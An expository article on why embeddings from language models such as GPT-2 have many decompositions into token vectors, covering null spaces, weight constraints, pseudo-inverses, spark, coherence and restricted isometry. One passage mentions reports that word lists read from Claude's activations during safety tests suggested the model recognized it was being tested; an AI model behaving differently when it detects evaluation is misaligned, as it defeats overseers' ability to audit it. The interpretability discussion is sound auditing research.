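# Non-unique decompositions of embeddings into token vectors

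## Token vectors, embeddings and sums

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of language inside a computer model. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, stores one such list for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary and computes many more as it processes a text. To find out what a computed list represents, researchers often try to rewrite it as a sum of the lists for single words. They then use those words to describe it, but different sets of words can have lists that add up to the same result.

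Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, where *ocean* is (3, 1), *winter* is (1, 3), *ship* is (4, 0) and *ice* is (0, 4). The vectors for *ocean* and *winter* add up to (4, 4), and so do those for *ship* and *ice*. The embedding (4, 4) can therefore be described exactly as "ocean, winter" or as "ship, ice", even though the two descriptions have no word in common. The sums alone don't determine which description is right, and "right" may not mean anything here until someone says what the description is for.

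### Weighted sums

Lists of this kind are vectors, and the numbers in them are coordinates. The vector (3, 1) can be drawn as an arrow to a point three steps to the right and one step up. Multiplying a vector by a number changes the length of its arrow, and also reverses its direction if the number is negative. A weighted sum multiplies each of several vectors by a number, called its weight, and adds the results. For example, 4 × *ocean* − 2 × *ship* = (12, 4) − (8, 0) = (4, 4), which is a third description of the same embedding, out of infinitely many. Negative weights like the one on *ship* are hard to interpret, and some researchers allow only weights of zero or more.

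The cosine of two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It equals the vectors' dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. *Ocean* and *ship* have a dot product of 12 and lengths of about 3.16 and 4, so their cosine is about 0.95. The cosine of *ship* and *ice* is 0.

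In real models, the cosine tracks meaning to some degree. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, from ten pairs of antonyms. They took the cosine of each direction with the vectors of 301 words in Google's Gemma-3 models and compared the results with ratings by survey respondents in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

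Some notation makes the problem easier to state. Write the vectors of all the words side by side as the columns of a table D, the dictionary. In the invented model D has two rows, (3, 1, 4, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 4). Write the weights as a second list x, with one entry, or coefficient, per word. The embedding e is then

e = Dx = x₁ × (first column) + x₂ × (second column) + … + x_V × (last column).

"Ocean, winter" is x = (1, 1, 0, 0), and "ship, ice" is x = (0, 0, 1, 1). A decomposition of e is any x for which Dx equals or approximates e. Its support is the set of words with non-zero coefficients. A decomposition is sparse if its support is small, and k-sparse if it uses at most k words.

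A sparser decomposition usually has a larger reconstruction error, which is the difference between the embedding and its approximation. The closest approximation to (4, 4) using *ocean* alone is 1.6 × (3, 1) = (4.8, 1.6). The error is (−0.8, 2.4), and its squared length is a fifth of the embedding's. Whether this one-word description is better than an exact two-word description depends on what the reader wants from it.

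### Tokens, and how many there are

Real dictionaries consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a model treats as single units. A model's vocabulary is its fixed set of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gets its tokens from byte pair encoding. This procedure starts from the 256 possible bytes and keeps joining sequences that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word stays in pieces. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, noticed that the plain procedure filled places in the vocabulary with variants like "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they prevented it from joining different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces.

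A "word list" is therefore a list of tokens, and many words cannot appear on it as single entries. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that, for most models, fewer than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual word database were single tokens. The database covers many languages and includes many rare words, so the share is higher for everyday English. Their examples of words that take several tokens include *meatless* and *herbivore*.

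The vocabulary size, V, and the number of coordinates in each vector, d (the embedding dimension), determine the size of the problem. Radford and colleagues give both numbers for the four versions of GPT-2.

| Version of GPT-2 | V | d | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| Medium | 50,257 | 1,024 | 49 |
| Large | 50,257 | 1,280 | 39 |
| Full | 50,257 | 1,600 | 31 |

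The paper labels the second version "345M", after its number of parameters. OpenAI later corrected the count to 355 million in a note to the published code and called that version "medium", so d is 1,024 for GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 also accepts at most 1,024 tokens of text at a time, but that limit is unrelated to d. Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2 Medium*, confirms the vocabulary size of 50,257. The dictionary of GPT-2 medium is therefore a table of 1,024 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 51 million numbers.

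GPT-2 is old and small by current standards, but V is larger than d in language models generally. Valois and colleagues put the usual range of d at 1,024 to 16,384 and that of V at 50,000 to 300,000. Even the smallest vocabulary paired with the largest dimension gives about three tokens per dimension. A dictionary like this is overcomplete, meaning that its vectors span the space and outnumber its dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread, notes in passing that there is therefore "no unique way to decompose" a vector over such a set.

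### What "embedding" refers to

Researchers use the word for three different objects, and a decomposition means something slightly different for each.

The simplest embedding is the input vector of a token. When a text enters a language model, the model replaces each token with that token's column in a stored table. The lookup ignores context, so *bank* gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The obvious candidate for the natural decomposition of this vector is the token itself with weight 1, even though a weighted sum of other token vectors can give the same result.

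A whole text can also have a single embedding. Search systems turn the query and each document into one vector and look for the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) presents a family of models for this purpose. The number of dimensions is of the same order as inside language models. *Evaluating Embedding Models and Pipeline Optimization for AI Search Quality* (2025) compares GTE-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 4,096. The tokens of the text are a reasonable candidate for the right list, but a network of many layers computes the final vector from them, and the result need not be the sum of their vectors.

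An activation is a vector that a model computes while it processes a text. In a modern language model, each position in the text has a running vector that every layer reads and updates. After the first layer or so, this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it encodes the model's prediction of the next token. In between, it holds the model's intermediate results, and there is no known correct answer to compare a description of them against. The original text gives some hints about what an activation should contain, but the interesting cases are activations that contain something the text does not.

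### Where the token vectors come from

Researchers can take the columns of D from several sources, including the input table and the output table, also called the unembedding matrix. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector in the output table, and a higher score makes the token more probable as the next one.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that the two tables are the same in GPT-2. Other models vary, sometimes within one family. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters as having a shared table and those with 8 billion or more as having separate tables. The weights in either table are fixed, which Kozlowski and colleagues count as an advantage because a relation between two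 token vectors then holds for every text that the model processes.

Researchers can also compute a vector for each token from how a small change in an activation would alter the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, averaged over many texts. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations* is based on this idea. Such vectors differ from layer to layer, so a single model has many dictionaries of this kind. Even if every decomposition were unique, two analysts could disagree about an activation because they started from different vectors for *ship*.

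### Why describe a vector with words

A person learns almost nothing from looking at 1,024 coordinates. A score for every token is no better. Dar and colleagues note that a human "cannot ingest a list of 50K tokens", so they keep only the tokens with the highest scores. In one test, they fine-tuned the top layers of a small GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, then translated the resulting parameter changes into tokens. Words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" came up for nearly every group of parameters. They judged only randomly drawn examples, by eye, but the result is hard to attribute to chance.

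Non-uniqueness matters more when the words reveal something that the model's output does not. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that during safety tests of Anthropic's Claude models, the lists of words read from the activations sometimes included words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized that it was being tested. An auditor who relies on such a list needs a reason to prefer it to another list that fits the activation equally well.

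The logit lens is the simplest tool for getting words out of activations. It multiplies an activation from the middle of the model by the output table, as though no layers remained, and ranks the tokens by the resulting scores. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and cautioned that it extracts only some of the information in the activation.

Each score is computed from the embedding and a single token vector, whereas the coefficients of a decomposition must be chosen together so that the weighted token vectors sum to the embedding. Ranking tokens by score therefore does not give a decomposition. In the invented model, the dot product of (4, 4) with each of the four word vectors is 16. The cosine ranks *ocean* and *winter* above *ship* and *ice* (0.89 against 0.71), but only because it divides by length, and *ship* and *ice* still sum to exactly (4, 4).

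The superposition hypothesis gives one reason to hope that a sum describes more than the analyst's own choice. It holds that models store many more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a property or concept that a model represents as a direction in its activation space. This is feasible because a space of n dimensions has room for far more than n directions that are nearly at right angles (the number grows exponentially with n), and features interfere little with one another if only a few are active at a time. An activation would then really be a sparse sum over an overcomplete set of directions. Those directions need not be token vectors. *Verbalizable Representations* treats its token vectors as a small part of the full set, and sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, do not use token vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues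 doubt that features overlap only because the space has too few dimensions. When they transformed the space to remove correlations between its directions, average agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%, which suggests that some of the overlap carries meaning.

### Shared embeddings and multiple decompositions

The number of decompositions of an embedding e depends on D and on the allowed coefficients, and e can have several even if only one text has that embedding. Whether two different texts can have the same embedding is a separate question about how texts are mapped to vectors.

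Two texts can have the same embedding without having different decompositions, as an example from Valois and colleagues shows. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2 splits *admit* into *ad* and *mit*, and the Spanish word *mitad* ("half") into *mit* and *ad*. If one embeds a word by adding its token vectors, the two words get the same embedding, because order does not affect a sum. The coefficients are also the same, 1 for *ad* and 1 for *mit*, so even a perfect method for finding the tokens would not reveal which word was the source.

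An embedding can have many decompositions even when it belongs to only one text. Suppose that a model gives every text its own embedding. Anyone with a complete record of texts and embeddings could then look up the text behind any vector in it. But D would still have more columns than rows, and each embedding would still have many decompositions, most of which correspond to no text. For example, a decomposition can give *ship* a weight of −2, but a text can't contain a word a negative number of times.

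The questions are the same in one special case, where the embedding is a plain sum of token vectors and each coefficient counts how often a token occurs. "Ocean winter" and "ship ice" are then two texts with the same embedding, and also two decompositions of it. This exact match depends on the invented model's round numbers, and would almost never occur with arbitrary decimal coordinates. When the coefficients can be any numbers, an embedding can have more than one decomposition without such a coincidence.

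## Why every embedding has infinitely many exact decompositions

Three vectors in a plane are enough to show where the freedom comes from. Let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), and let the embedding be e = (2, 1). Then

e = 2a + b = a + c = 2c − b.

The sums agree because a + b equals c. Starting from any decomposition of e, one can take away one a and one b, add one c, and end at the same point. The exchange also works in fractions and in reverse. If t is the weight of c, then

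e = (2 − t)a + (1 − t)b + tc,

and every real number t gives an exact decomposition. The values 0, 1 and 2 give the three sums above, t = ½ gives 1.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c, and t = 100 gives −98a − 99b + 100c. This family is complete, because the weight of c determines the other two: the first coordinate has to come to 2 and the second to 1.

### From three tokens to 50,257

The exchange in the plane corresponds to the list of coefficients (−1, −1, 1), whose weighted sum −a − b + c is zero. The null space of a dictionary D is the set of all lists n for which Dn = 0. If x is a decomposition of e, then so is x + n, since D(x + n) = Dx + Dn = e + 0 = e. Conversely, if x and x′ are both decompositions of e, then D(x′ − x) = e − e = 0, so they differ by a member of the null space. Adding every member of the null space to any one decomposition of e therefore gives all of its decompositions.

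The rank of D is the number of dimensions that the token vectors span. The rank and the dimension of the null space add up to V, the number of columns. Since the rank can't exceed d, the null space has at least V − d dimensions. In the plane that is 3 − 2 = 1, which is why a single number t describes the whole family. For GPT-2 medium this minimum is 50,257 − 1,024 = 49,233.

If the token vectors span all 1,024 dimensions, every possible embedding has exact decompositions, which form a family with 49,233 dimensions. If they span fewer, embeddings outside the span have no exact decomposition, and each embedding inside it has a family of decompositions with more than 49,233 dimensions.

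Suppose that the token vectors are in general position, meaning that no 1,024 of them are linearly dependent. (Vectors are linearly dependent if one of them is a weighted sum of the others.) An analyst could then pick any 49,233 tokens, give them random weights, and subtract their weighted sum from the embedding. Exactly one set of weights on the remaining 1,024 tokens makes up the difference. So *ship* can appear in an exact decomposition of any activation, with any weight the analyst likes, and its presence in one such decomposition is no evidence that the activation has anything to do with ships.

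The analyst could also set those 49,233 weights to zero, so any 1,024 tokens are enough for an exact decomposition. There are about 5 × 10^2169 ways to choose them. The vocabulary of *ocean*, *winter*, *ship* and *ice* has six pairs, and each pair gives a different decomposition of (4, 4). For example, *ocean* and *ice* need weights of 4/3 and 2/3. Two choices of tokens can give the same decomposition if some weights are zero, but this only happens for special embeddings. One example in the plane is (1, 1), where the pair a, c and the pair b, c both reduce to c alone.

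General position is an assumption about the token vectors, and a real table could violate it, for example if two tokens had identical vectors. The number of supports would then change, but the null space would still have at least 49,233 dimensions, because that bound depends only on the table's shape.

Exact decompositions are also usually long. The weighted sums of any 1,023 token vectors fill only a flat slice of a 1,024-dimensional space, and all such slices together have no volume. Almost every vector therefore needs at least 1,024 tokens for an exact decomposition, which is too many to read comfortably. Embeddings with an exact decomposition into a handful of tokens are rare, and under suitable conditions on D, that decomposition is the only one that short.

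### Forbidding negative weights

An analyst who finds negative weights such as "minus two ships" meaningless can require all weights to be zero or more. In the plane example, the weights 2 − t, 1 − t and t meet this requirement only when t is between 0 and 1. This rules out 2c − b but still leaves infinitely many decompositions, from 2a + b (t = 0) to a + c (t = 1).

The sums that non-negative weights can produce form a cone. For a, b and c, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, including its edges. The position of an embedding relative to the cone decides how many decompositions it has:

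- (−1, 0) lies outside the cone and has none.
- (3, 0) lies on an edge and has one, 3a, because any amount of b or c would lift the sum off the edge.
- (2, 1) lies inside and has infinitely many.

Embeddings strictly inside the cone always have infinitely many non-negative decompositions when the token vectors span the space and outnumber its dimensions. Subtracting a small enough positive multiple δ of every token vector from such an embedding leaves a point still in the cone, which therefore has a non-negative decomposition. Adding δ back to every coefficient gives a decomposition of the original embedding in which all the weights are positive, and a small enough step in any direction of the null space keeps them positive. For GPT-2 medium, the weights can therefore still vary in all 49,233 dimensions of the null space, though the non-negativity rule limits how far. On the boundary of the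 cone, uniqueness depends on the token vectors there, and two with the same direction are enough to make the decomposition non-unique.

A theorem that goes back to Constantin Carathéodory's work of 1911 shows that any vector in the cone is a sum of at most d token vectors with non-negative weights. If a decomposition uses more than d tokens, their vectors are linearly dependent, so the weights can be adjusted without changing the sum. The proof adjusts them until one weight falls to zero, drops that token, and repeats until at most d tokens remain.

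In the plane, 1.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c can be reduced in two ways. Trading a and b for c until b runs out gives a + c. Trading c for a and b until c runs out gives 2a + b. Both results use two tokens, consistent with the theorem, but the direction of the trade determines which two. For GPT-2 medium, the theorem guarantees a non-negative decomposition into at most 1,024 tokens, but not that it is unique.

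### Making the weights sum to one

Requiring the weights to sum to one makes a decomposition a kind of average. In the plane, the weights sum to (2 − t) + (1 − t) + t = 3 − t, so t must be 2, and the only decomposition left is 2c − b. It is also the only one of the three original sums with a negative weight. It is unique because three tokens in a plane leave one degree of freedom, which the new equation removes. In GPT-2 medium, the same equation removes only one of 49,233 degrees of freedom, so infinitely many decompositions remain.

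Under both rules, the only allowed sums are weighted averages. These fill the convex hull of the token vectors, which for a, b and c is the triangle with those corners. The point (2, 1) lies outside the triangle, so it is not a weighted average of a, b and c. When V is greater than d + 1, points strictly inside the hull have infinitely many decompositions, for the same reason as before. Carathéodory's limit rises by one, to 1,025 tokens.

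A corner of the hull, however, has only one decomposition, itself, because it is not an average of other points in the hull. Rescaling all the token vectors to length 1 makes every token a corner, because an average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. For the input vector of a single token, the two rules together then give the token itself with weight 1. They don't determine a unique decomposition for the embedding of a text or for an activation that lies inside the hull.

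### Allowing only whole numbers

Restricting the weights to whole numbers has a much stronger effect. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a bag of tokens, a list in which repeats count but order does not. Two different bags have the same sum only if the difference between their coefficients, a nonzero vector z of whole numbers, is in the null space. For example, "ocean winter" and "ship ice" have the same sum because *ocean* + *winter* − *ship* − *ice* = 0.

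If the coordinates of D come from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 no two different bags of tokens have exactly the same sum. Two bags have the same sum only if Dz = 0, where z is the difference between their token counts. For any one nonzero z, this condition imposes 1,024 equations on the token vectors, and a small random change to any token vector in the sum would break them, so they hold with probability zero. There are infinitely many possible z, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a numbered sequence of events with probability zero still has total probability zero. The null space of D therefore contains no whole-number vector except zero, even though it has 49,233 dimensions.

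This is an idealization, since a computer stores each coordinate with a limited number of digits. It also assumes that the model sums its token vectors. If the model averages them instead, "ship ice" and "ship ice ship ice" trivially have the same embedding, because repeating the whole text doesn't change the average.

### How close different bags must come

A bag can be hard to identify even if its sum is unique, because another bag's sum may be so close that a small error would confuse the two. A volume argument shows when such close pairs become unavoidable.

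Suppose that N points lie within distance 1 of the origin in d dimensions, and that any two of them are at least ε apart. Draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each point. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so N × (ε/2)^d can't exceed (1 + ε/2)^d, and therefore

N ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d.

Mathematicians use this bound in many fields. *Unified Toolbox for Multipartite Entanglement Certification* (2025), a quantum physics paper, contains the same short proof. *Improved bounds for lines and 1-separated sets in Euclidean Ramsey theory* (2026) includes a lemma for any radius r and spacing t, where the bound is (2r/t + 1)^n points in n dimensions.

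Two vectors of length 1 at distance ε = 0.3 have a cosine of about 0.955, so their directions are about as close as those of *ocean* and *ship*. With d = 1,024, at most about 6.9 × 10^905 points can lie within distance 1 of the origin and all be at least 0.3 apart. GPT-2's vocabulary gives slightly more bags of 350 tokens, about 7.1 × 10^905, so any rule that assigns these bags to points in that region must place at least two of them less than 0.3 apart. If order matters, 193 tokens are enough, because the same tokens can be arranged into many texts. Reducing ε to 0.03 only raises the bag size at which near-collisions become unavoidable to roughly 850 tokens.

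These lengths are upper limits, and simple rules give different bags nearby embeddings at much shorter lengths. If every token vector has length 1 and the embedding is their average, replacing one token in a bag of k moves the average by at most 2/k, so bags of seven tokens that differ in a single token are less than 0.3 apart. Two bags of 23 tokens with none in common are about 0.29 apart if all their vectors are at right angles, because the average of many perpendicular vectors is short. The two averages are still at right angles to each other, so rescaling them to length 1 would separate them again. The limit of 350 tokens applies even after rescaling.

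Almost all bags of 350 random tokens are gibberish, so the bound does not guarantee that any two sensible texts are close. It also does not show whether the two close bags differ in one token or in all 350.

### Choosing the smallest weights

An analyst who wants a single answer can also keep all real-valued weights and choose the decomposition with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If the token vectors span the space, there is a formula for it:

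x* = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹e.

Here Dᵀ, the transpose of D, is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the formula by D gives DDᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹e = e, so x* is an exact decomposition. Every other decomposition has the form x* + n with Dn = 0. The dot product of x* and n equals the dot product of (DDᵀ)⁻¹e and Dn, which is zero, so x* and n are at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖x* + n‖² = ‖x*‖² + ‖n‖².

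The right-hand side is smallest when n = 0 and only then, so x* is the unique decomposition of minimum norm.

In the minimum-norm decomposition, each token's weight is the dot product of its vector with y = (DDᵀ)⁻¹e, so the weight is zero only if the two vectors are exactly at right angles. For e = (2, 1) in the plane, y is (1, 0), which is at right angles to b, so the decomposition is a + c. For e = (3, 1), the method gives (5/3)a − (1/3)b + (4/3)c, even though 2a + c is also exact, uses fewer tokens and has no negative weights. Among 50,257 token vectors, an exact right angle would be rare, so the minimum-norm decomposition generally gives almost every token a nonzero weight.

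It spreads the weight because squaring penalizes large coefficients more than small ones. For the embedding (4, 4), it assigns ½ to each of *ocean*, *winter*, *ship* and *ice*, which is the average of the two rival descriptions. The results are odder when the embedding is a token's own vector. For (3, 1), the vector of *ocean*, the weights are 0.45 for *ship*, 0.35 for *ocean*, 0.15 for *winter* and 0.05 for *ice*, which would make *ship* the best description of *ocean*.

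The dilution gets worse as the vocabulary grows. The weight that each token receives in the decomposition of its own vector is a diagonal entry of the matrix Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D. These entries add up to d, so the average weight is d/V, which is about 0.02 for GPT-2 medium. The rule picks exactly one decomposition for every embedding by minimizing the sum of the squared weights, which does not favour the tokens that a person would recognize as the content.

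### Which inverse to use

The matrix Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudo-inverse of D. Dar and colleagues considered using it to translate GPT-2's parameters into tokens, because their derivation requires a matrix that D exactly undoes. In practice they used the transpose Dᵀ, which gives the same kind of scores as the logit lens. These scores generally don't work as decomposition weights. In the plane, the scores of (2, 1) are 2, 1 and 3, but 2a + b + 3c is (5, 4), which points in a different direction. The scores would be proportional to the minimum-norm weights for every embedding only if DDᵀ were a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the token vectors covered all directions evenly.

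Their reason was that they keep only the largest entries of each list, and a sum over 50,257 tokens can be exact even when its few largest terms approximate the total poorly. To measure this, they drew 300 random vectors and computed the dot product of each pair. They then converted both vectors into lists of token weights, using D for one and the candidate inverse for the other, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each list, and computed the dot product again. The average agreement, measured as cosine similarity, was 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse and 0.83 for the transpose.

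Whether the transpose works better than the pseudo-inverse depends on what one translates and how many tokens one keeps. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose did better with lists of 10 to 500 tokens, although the pseudo-inverse came close on activations. The pseudo-inverse did better with much longer lists. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse was erratic but better for most list lengths. Dar and colleagues still preferred the transpose because it was more predictable.

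They did use the pseudo-inverse when nobody had to read the tokens. In one experiment, they converted activations of GPT-2 medium into token scores, then used the pseudo-inverse of a smaller GPT-2's table to turn the scores into activations for that model. The smaller model's top layers then classified film reviews, reaching about 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 runs, compared with 50% for guessing. The pseudo-inverse suited this experiment because it required an exact reconstruction rather than a list with readable tokens at the top.

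A model's designers can also remove the conflict between scores and exact sums in advance. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) builds both tables from a common V × d matrix Z whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The input table is ZT⁻¹ and the output table is TZᵀ, where T is an invertible symmetric d × d matrix that the model learns. Because ZᵀZ is the identity, the output table times the input table, TZᵀZT⁻¹, is also the identity. Sharing one table between input and output, as GPT-2 does, doesn't remove the conflict, because a table's transpose is not in general its pseudo-inverse.

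By these definitions, the input vectors, weighted by an activation's output scores, sum to exactly that activation, and these scores are the minimum-norm weights that do so. Gu and colleagues tested the design on models with 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters. It lowered the training loss when they continued training existing models, but the constraint could hinder optimization when they trained models from scratch. In such a model, the logit lens produces an exact decomposition, but nearly every token in the vocabulary has a weight, so looking only at the ten highest scores still leaves out most of the terms in the sum.

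## When a decomposition into few tokens is unique

Most vectors have no exact decomposition into a few tokens, but an embedding that is the sum of ten token vectors does. Whether a different list of ten tokens could have the same sum depends on the smallest number of token vectors that can be linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, called this number the spark of the dictionary. A zero vector is dependent by itself, so a dictionary that contains one has spark 1. Without zero vectors, two token vectors that point in the same or opposite directions give a spark of 2.

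### The spark theorem

If an embedding has a decomposition x with fewer than spark/2 tokens, then every other decomposition of that embedding has more than spark/2 tokens, so x is its unique shortest decomposition.

To prove this, let y be another decomposition. Since Dx = Dy, the difference x − y is a nonzero member of the null space, and the tokens on which it is nonzero have linearly dependent vectors. There are at least spark(D) of these tokens, by the definition of the spark. Each of them has a nonzero weight in x or in y, so

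(number of tokens in x) + (number of tokens in y) ≥ spark(D).

If x accounts for less than half of the right-hand side, y must account for more than half.

In the plane example with a, b and c, no two vectors are parallel but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. A one-token decomposition is therefore unique. For example, 3c is the only one-token decomposition of (3, 3). Two is more than half the spark, so uniqueness is not guaranteed for two tokens, and the embedding (2, 1) can be written as both 2a + b and a + c. The vocabulary of *ocean*, *winter*, *ship* and *ice* also has spark 3, because any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

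No theorem of this kind can guarantee uniqueness beyond half the spark. The vectors in a smallest dependent set of tokens have a weighted sum, with nonzero weights, that equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different decompositions of the same vector, each using about half as many tokens as the spark. For example, in the plane, a + b − c = 0 becomes a + b = c.

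If the token vectors of GPT-2 medium are in general position, their spark is 1,025, the highest value possible in 1,024 dimensions. In that case, an embedding has at most one exact decomposition into 512 or fewer tokens. Vectors with random coordinates from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1.

The limit of 512 tokens holds for every choice of weights. If the weights are random, the limit rises to 1,023. The weighted sums of one set of k tokens fill a k-dimensional subspace. When k is below 1,024, the sums of a different set of at most k tokens overlap with that subspace only in a subspace of lower dimension. There are finitely many other sets, and finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces can't fill a k-dimensional one, so a random sum avoids all of them with probability 1. A list of 513 to 1,023 tokens can therefore have an equally short alternative, but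 only for special weights.

Confirming that a real dictionary has a high spark is rarely possible. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dictionary. Checking that no ten token vectors of GPT-2 medium are dependent would require testing about 3 × 10^40 groups of ten.

### A guarantee from pairwise cosines

Pairs of tokens are much easier to check than groups of ten. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs, and a computer can go through them quickly. The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different token vectors. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes it as a measure of how suitable a matrix is for recovering sparse lists, where smaller is better.

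A low coherence implies a high spark. To see why, rescale all token vectors to length 1, which changes the weights in a decomposition but not its tokens. Suppose that p of them, v₁ to v_p, are dependent, with nonzero weights n₁ to n_p whose weighted sum is zero. Number them so that n₁ is the largest weight in absolute value. Then

n₁v₁ = −(n₂v₂ + … + n_pv_p).

Now take the dot product of both sides with v₁. The left side becomes n₁. Each of the p − 1 terms on the right has an absolute value of at most μ|n₁|. It follows that 1 ≤ (p − 1)μ, so p is at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a decomposition into k tokens is the only one that short whenever

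k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The coherence can't be arbitrarily small when there are more tokens than dimensions. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((V − d) / (d(V − 1))).

The lower bound on the largest absolute cosine between different tokens comes from the table of all V² cosines, which is DᵀD when the token vectors have length 1. This table has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Those eigenvalues add up to V, so their squares add up to at least V²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting V for the cosine of each token with itself and dividing by the V(V − 1) remaining entries gives an average squared cosine of at least (V − d)/(d(V − 1)), so the largest squared cosine between different tokens is also at least this large.

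For V = 50,257 and d = 1,024, the bound is 0.031, and the coherence guarantee covers decompositions into at most 16 tokens. This limit is not much higher for larger models, because it grows only with the square root of d. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 as having 129,280 tokens and 7,168 dimensions, so its limit is 44.

Most dictionaries have a coherence well above the Welch bound. If all 50,257 vectors point in random directions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.19, and the guarantee shrinks to 3 tokens. The same random dictionary is in general position with probability 1, so its true limit is 512 tokens. The coherence guarantee is weaker because the closest pair alone determines μ, and the proof then uses μ as the bound for every pair.

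Tropp's *Greed is Good* introduced a finer measure, the cumulative coherence. For a number m, it is the largest total of absolute cosines between one token and m others. Almost the same proof as above shows that a decomposition into k tokens is unique if the cumulative coherence for 2k − 1 is below 1. Suppose each token has one variant at cosine 0.5 and all other cosines are at most 0.05. The ordinary coherence is 0.5, which guarantees uniqueness only for decompositions into one token. The cumulative coherence for nine others is at most 0.5 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.9, which guarantees uniqueness for up to five tokens. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) sharpens the bound on the spark by also using the second-largest cosine and how often the large ones occur.

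### Restricted isometry

Uniqueness alone doesn't rule out a different short list whose sum is almost the same. A stronger condition, restricted isometry, covers that case too. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) motivates it by noting that the difference between two s-sparse lists is in general 2s-sparse. To keep any two k-token lists apart, one can therefore ask that D nearly preserve the length of every list z with at most 2k nonzero weights:

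(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

If this holds with δ below 1, the only such z with Dz = 0 is zero, so the spark is greater than 2k and k-token decompositions are unique. Two k-token lists whose weight vectors are a distance of 1 apart also have embeddings at least √(1 − δ) apart. This minimum distance is 0.9 when δ = 0.19, but only 0.1 when δ = 0.99.

For token vectors of length 1, the condition always holds with δ = (2k − 1)μ, but this is only useful when the coherence is low. Finding the smallest δ for a given dictionary is hard because, as with the spark, there are too many groups of tokens to check, so researchers usually prove restricted isometry for random dictionaries. *Mathematics of Data Science* estimates that the dimension needs to be on the order of 2k ln(V/2k). The estimate leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the required dimension grows but doesn't give a limit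 for d = 1,024.

### The bound for random dictionaries

A more exact result exists for one particular rule for choosing a decomposition. The L1 norm of a list is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the rule picks the exact decomposition with the smallest L1 norm. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) considers a fixed list of k weights and a random D whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The rule recovers the list with high probability if

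d ≥ 2k ln(V/k) + 5k/4 + 1.

With V = 50,257, the right-hand side is 1,021.6 for k = 71 and 1,033.9 for k = 72, so 1,024 dimensions are enough for 71 tokens.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the probability of success, which falls as the list approaches the maximum length the dimension allows. The bound is 99% for lists of up to 56 tokens, but only about 0.1% at the limit of 71. The real success rates may be much higher.

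For any particular list of 56 tokens, at least 99% of random dictionaries work, but a single dictionary need not work for all such lists.

### The limits side by side

These are the limits for V = 50,257 and d = 1,024.

| Property of the dictionary | Largest k | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| General position | 512 | An exact decomposition into k tokens is the only one that short |
| Random normal entries | 71 (56 for a probability of at least 99%) | For a given k-token list, the decomposition with the smallest L1 norm is that list, with some probability |
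| Lowest coherence that the Welch bound allows (0.031) | 16 | The same as general position, but one can check it from pairwise cosines |
| Coherence of at least 1/3 but below 1 | 1 | A one-token decomposition is the only one with a single token |
| Two tokens with the same direction | 0 | Nothing in general, since either token can replace the other |

Every row states a sufficient condition. For example, the coherence formula gives a limit of 1 for a vocabulary in which two tokens have a cosine of 0.95. But if that vocabulary is in general position, as it may well be, all exact decompositions into 512 tokens or fewer are still unique. Proving that an embedding has two short decompositions requires producing both. A high cosine between two tokens doesn't prove this, and it is even weaker evidence about embeddings that involve neither token.

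### Near-duplicates in real vocabularies

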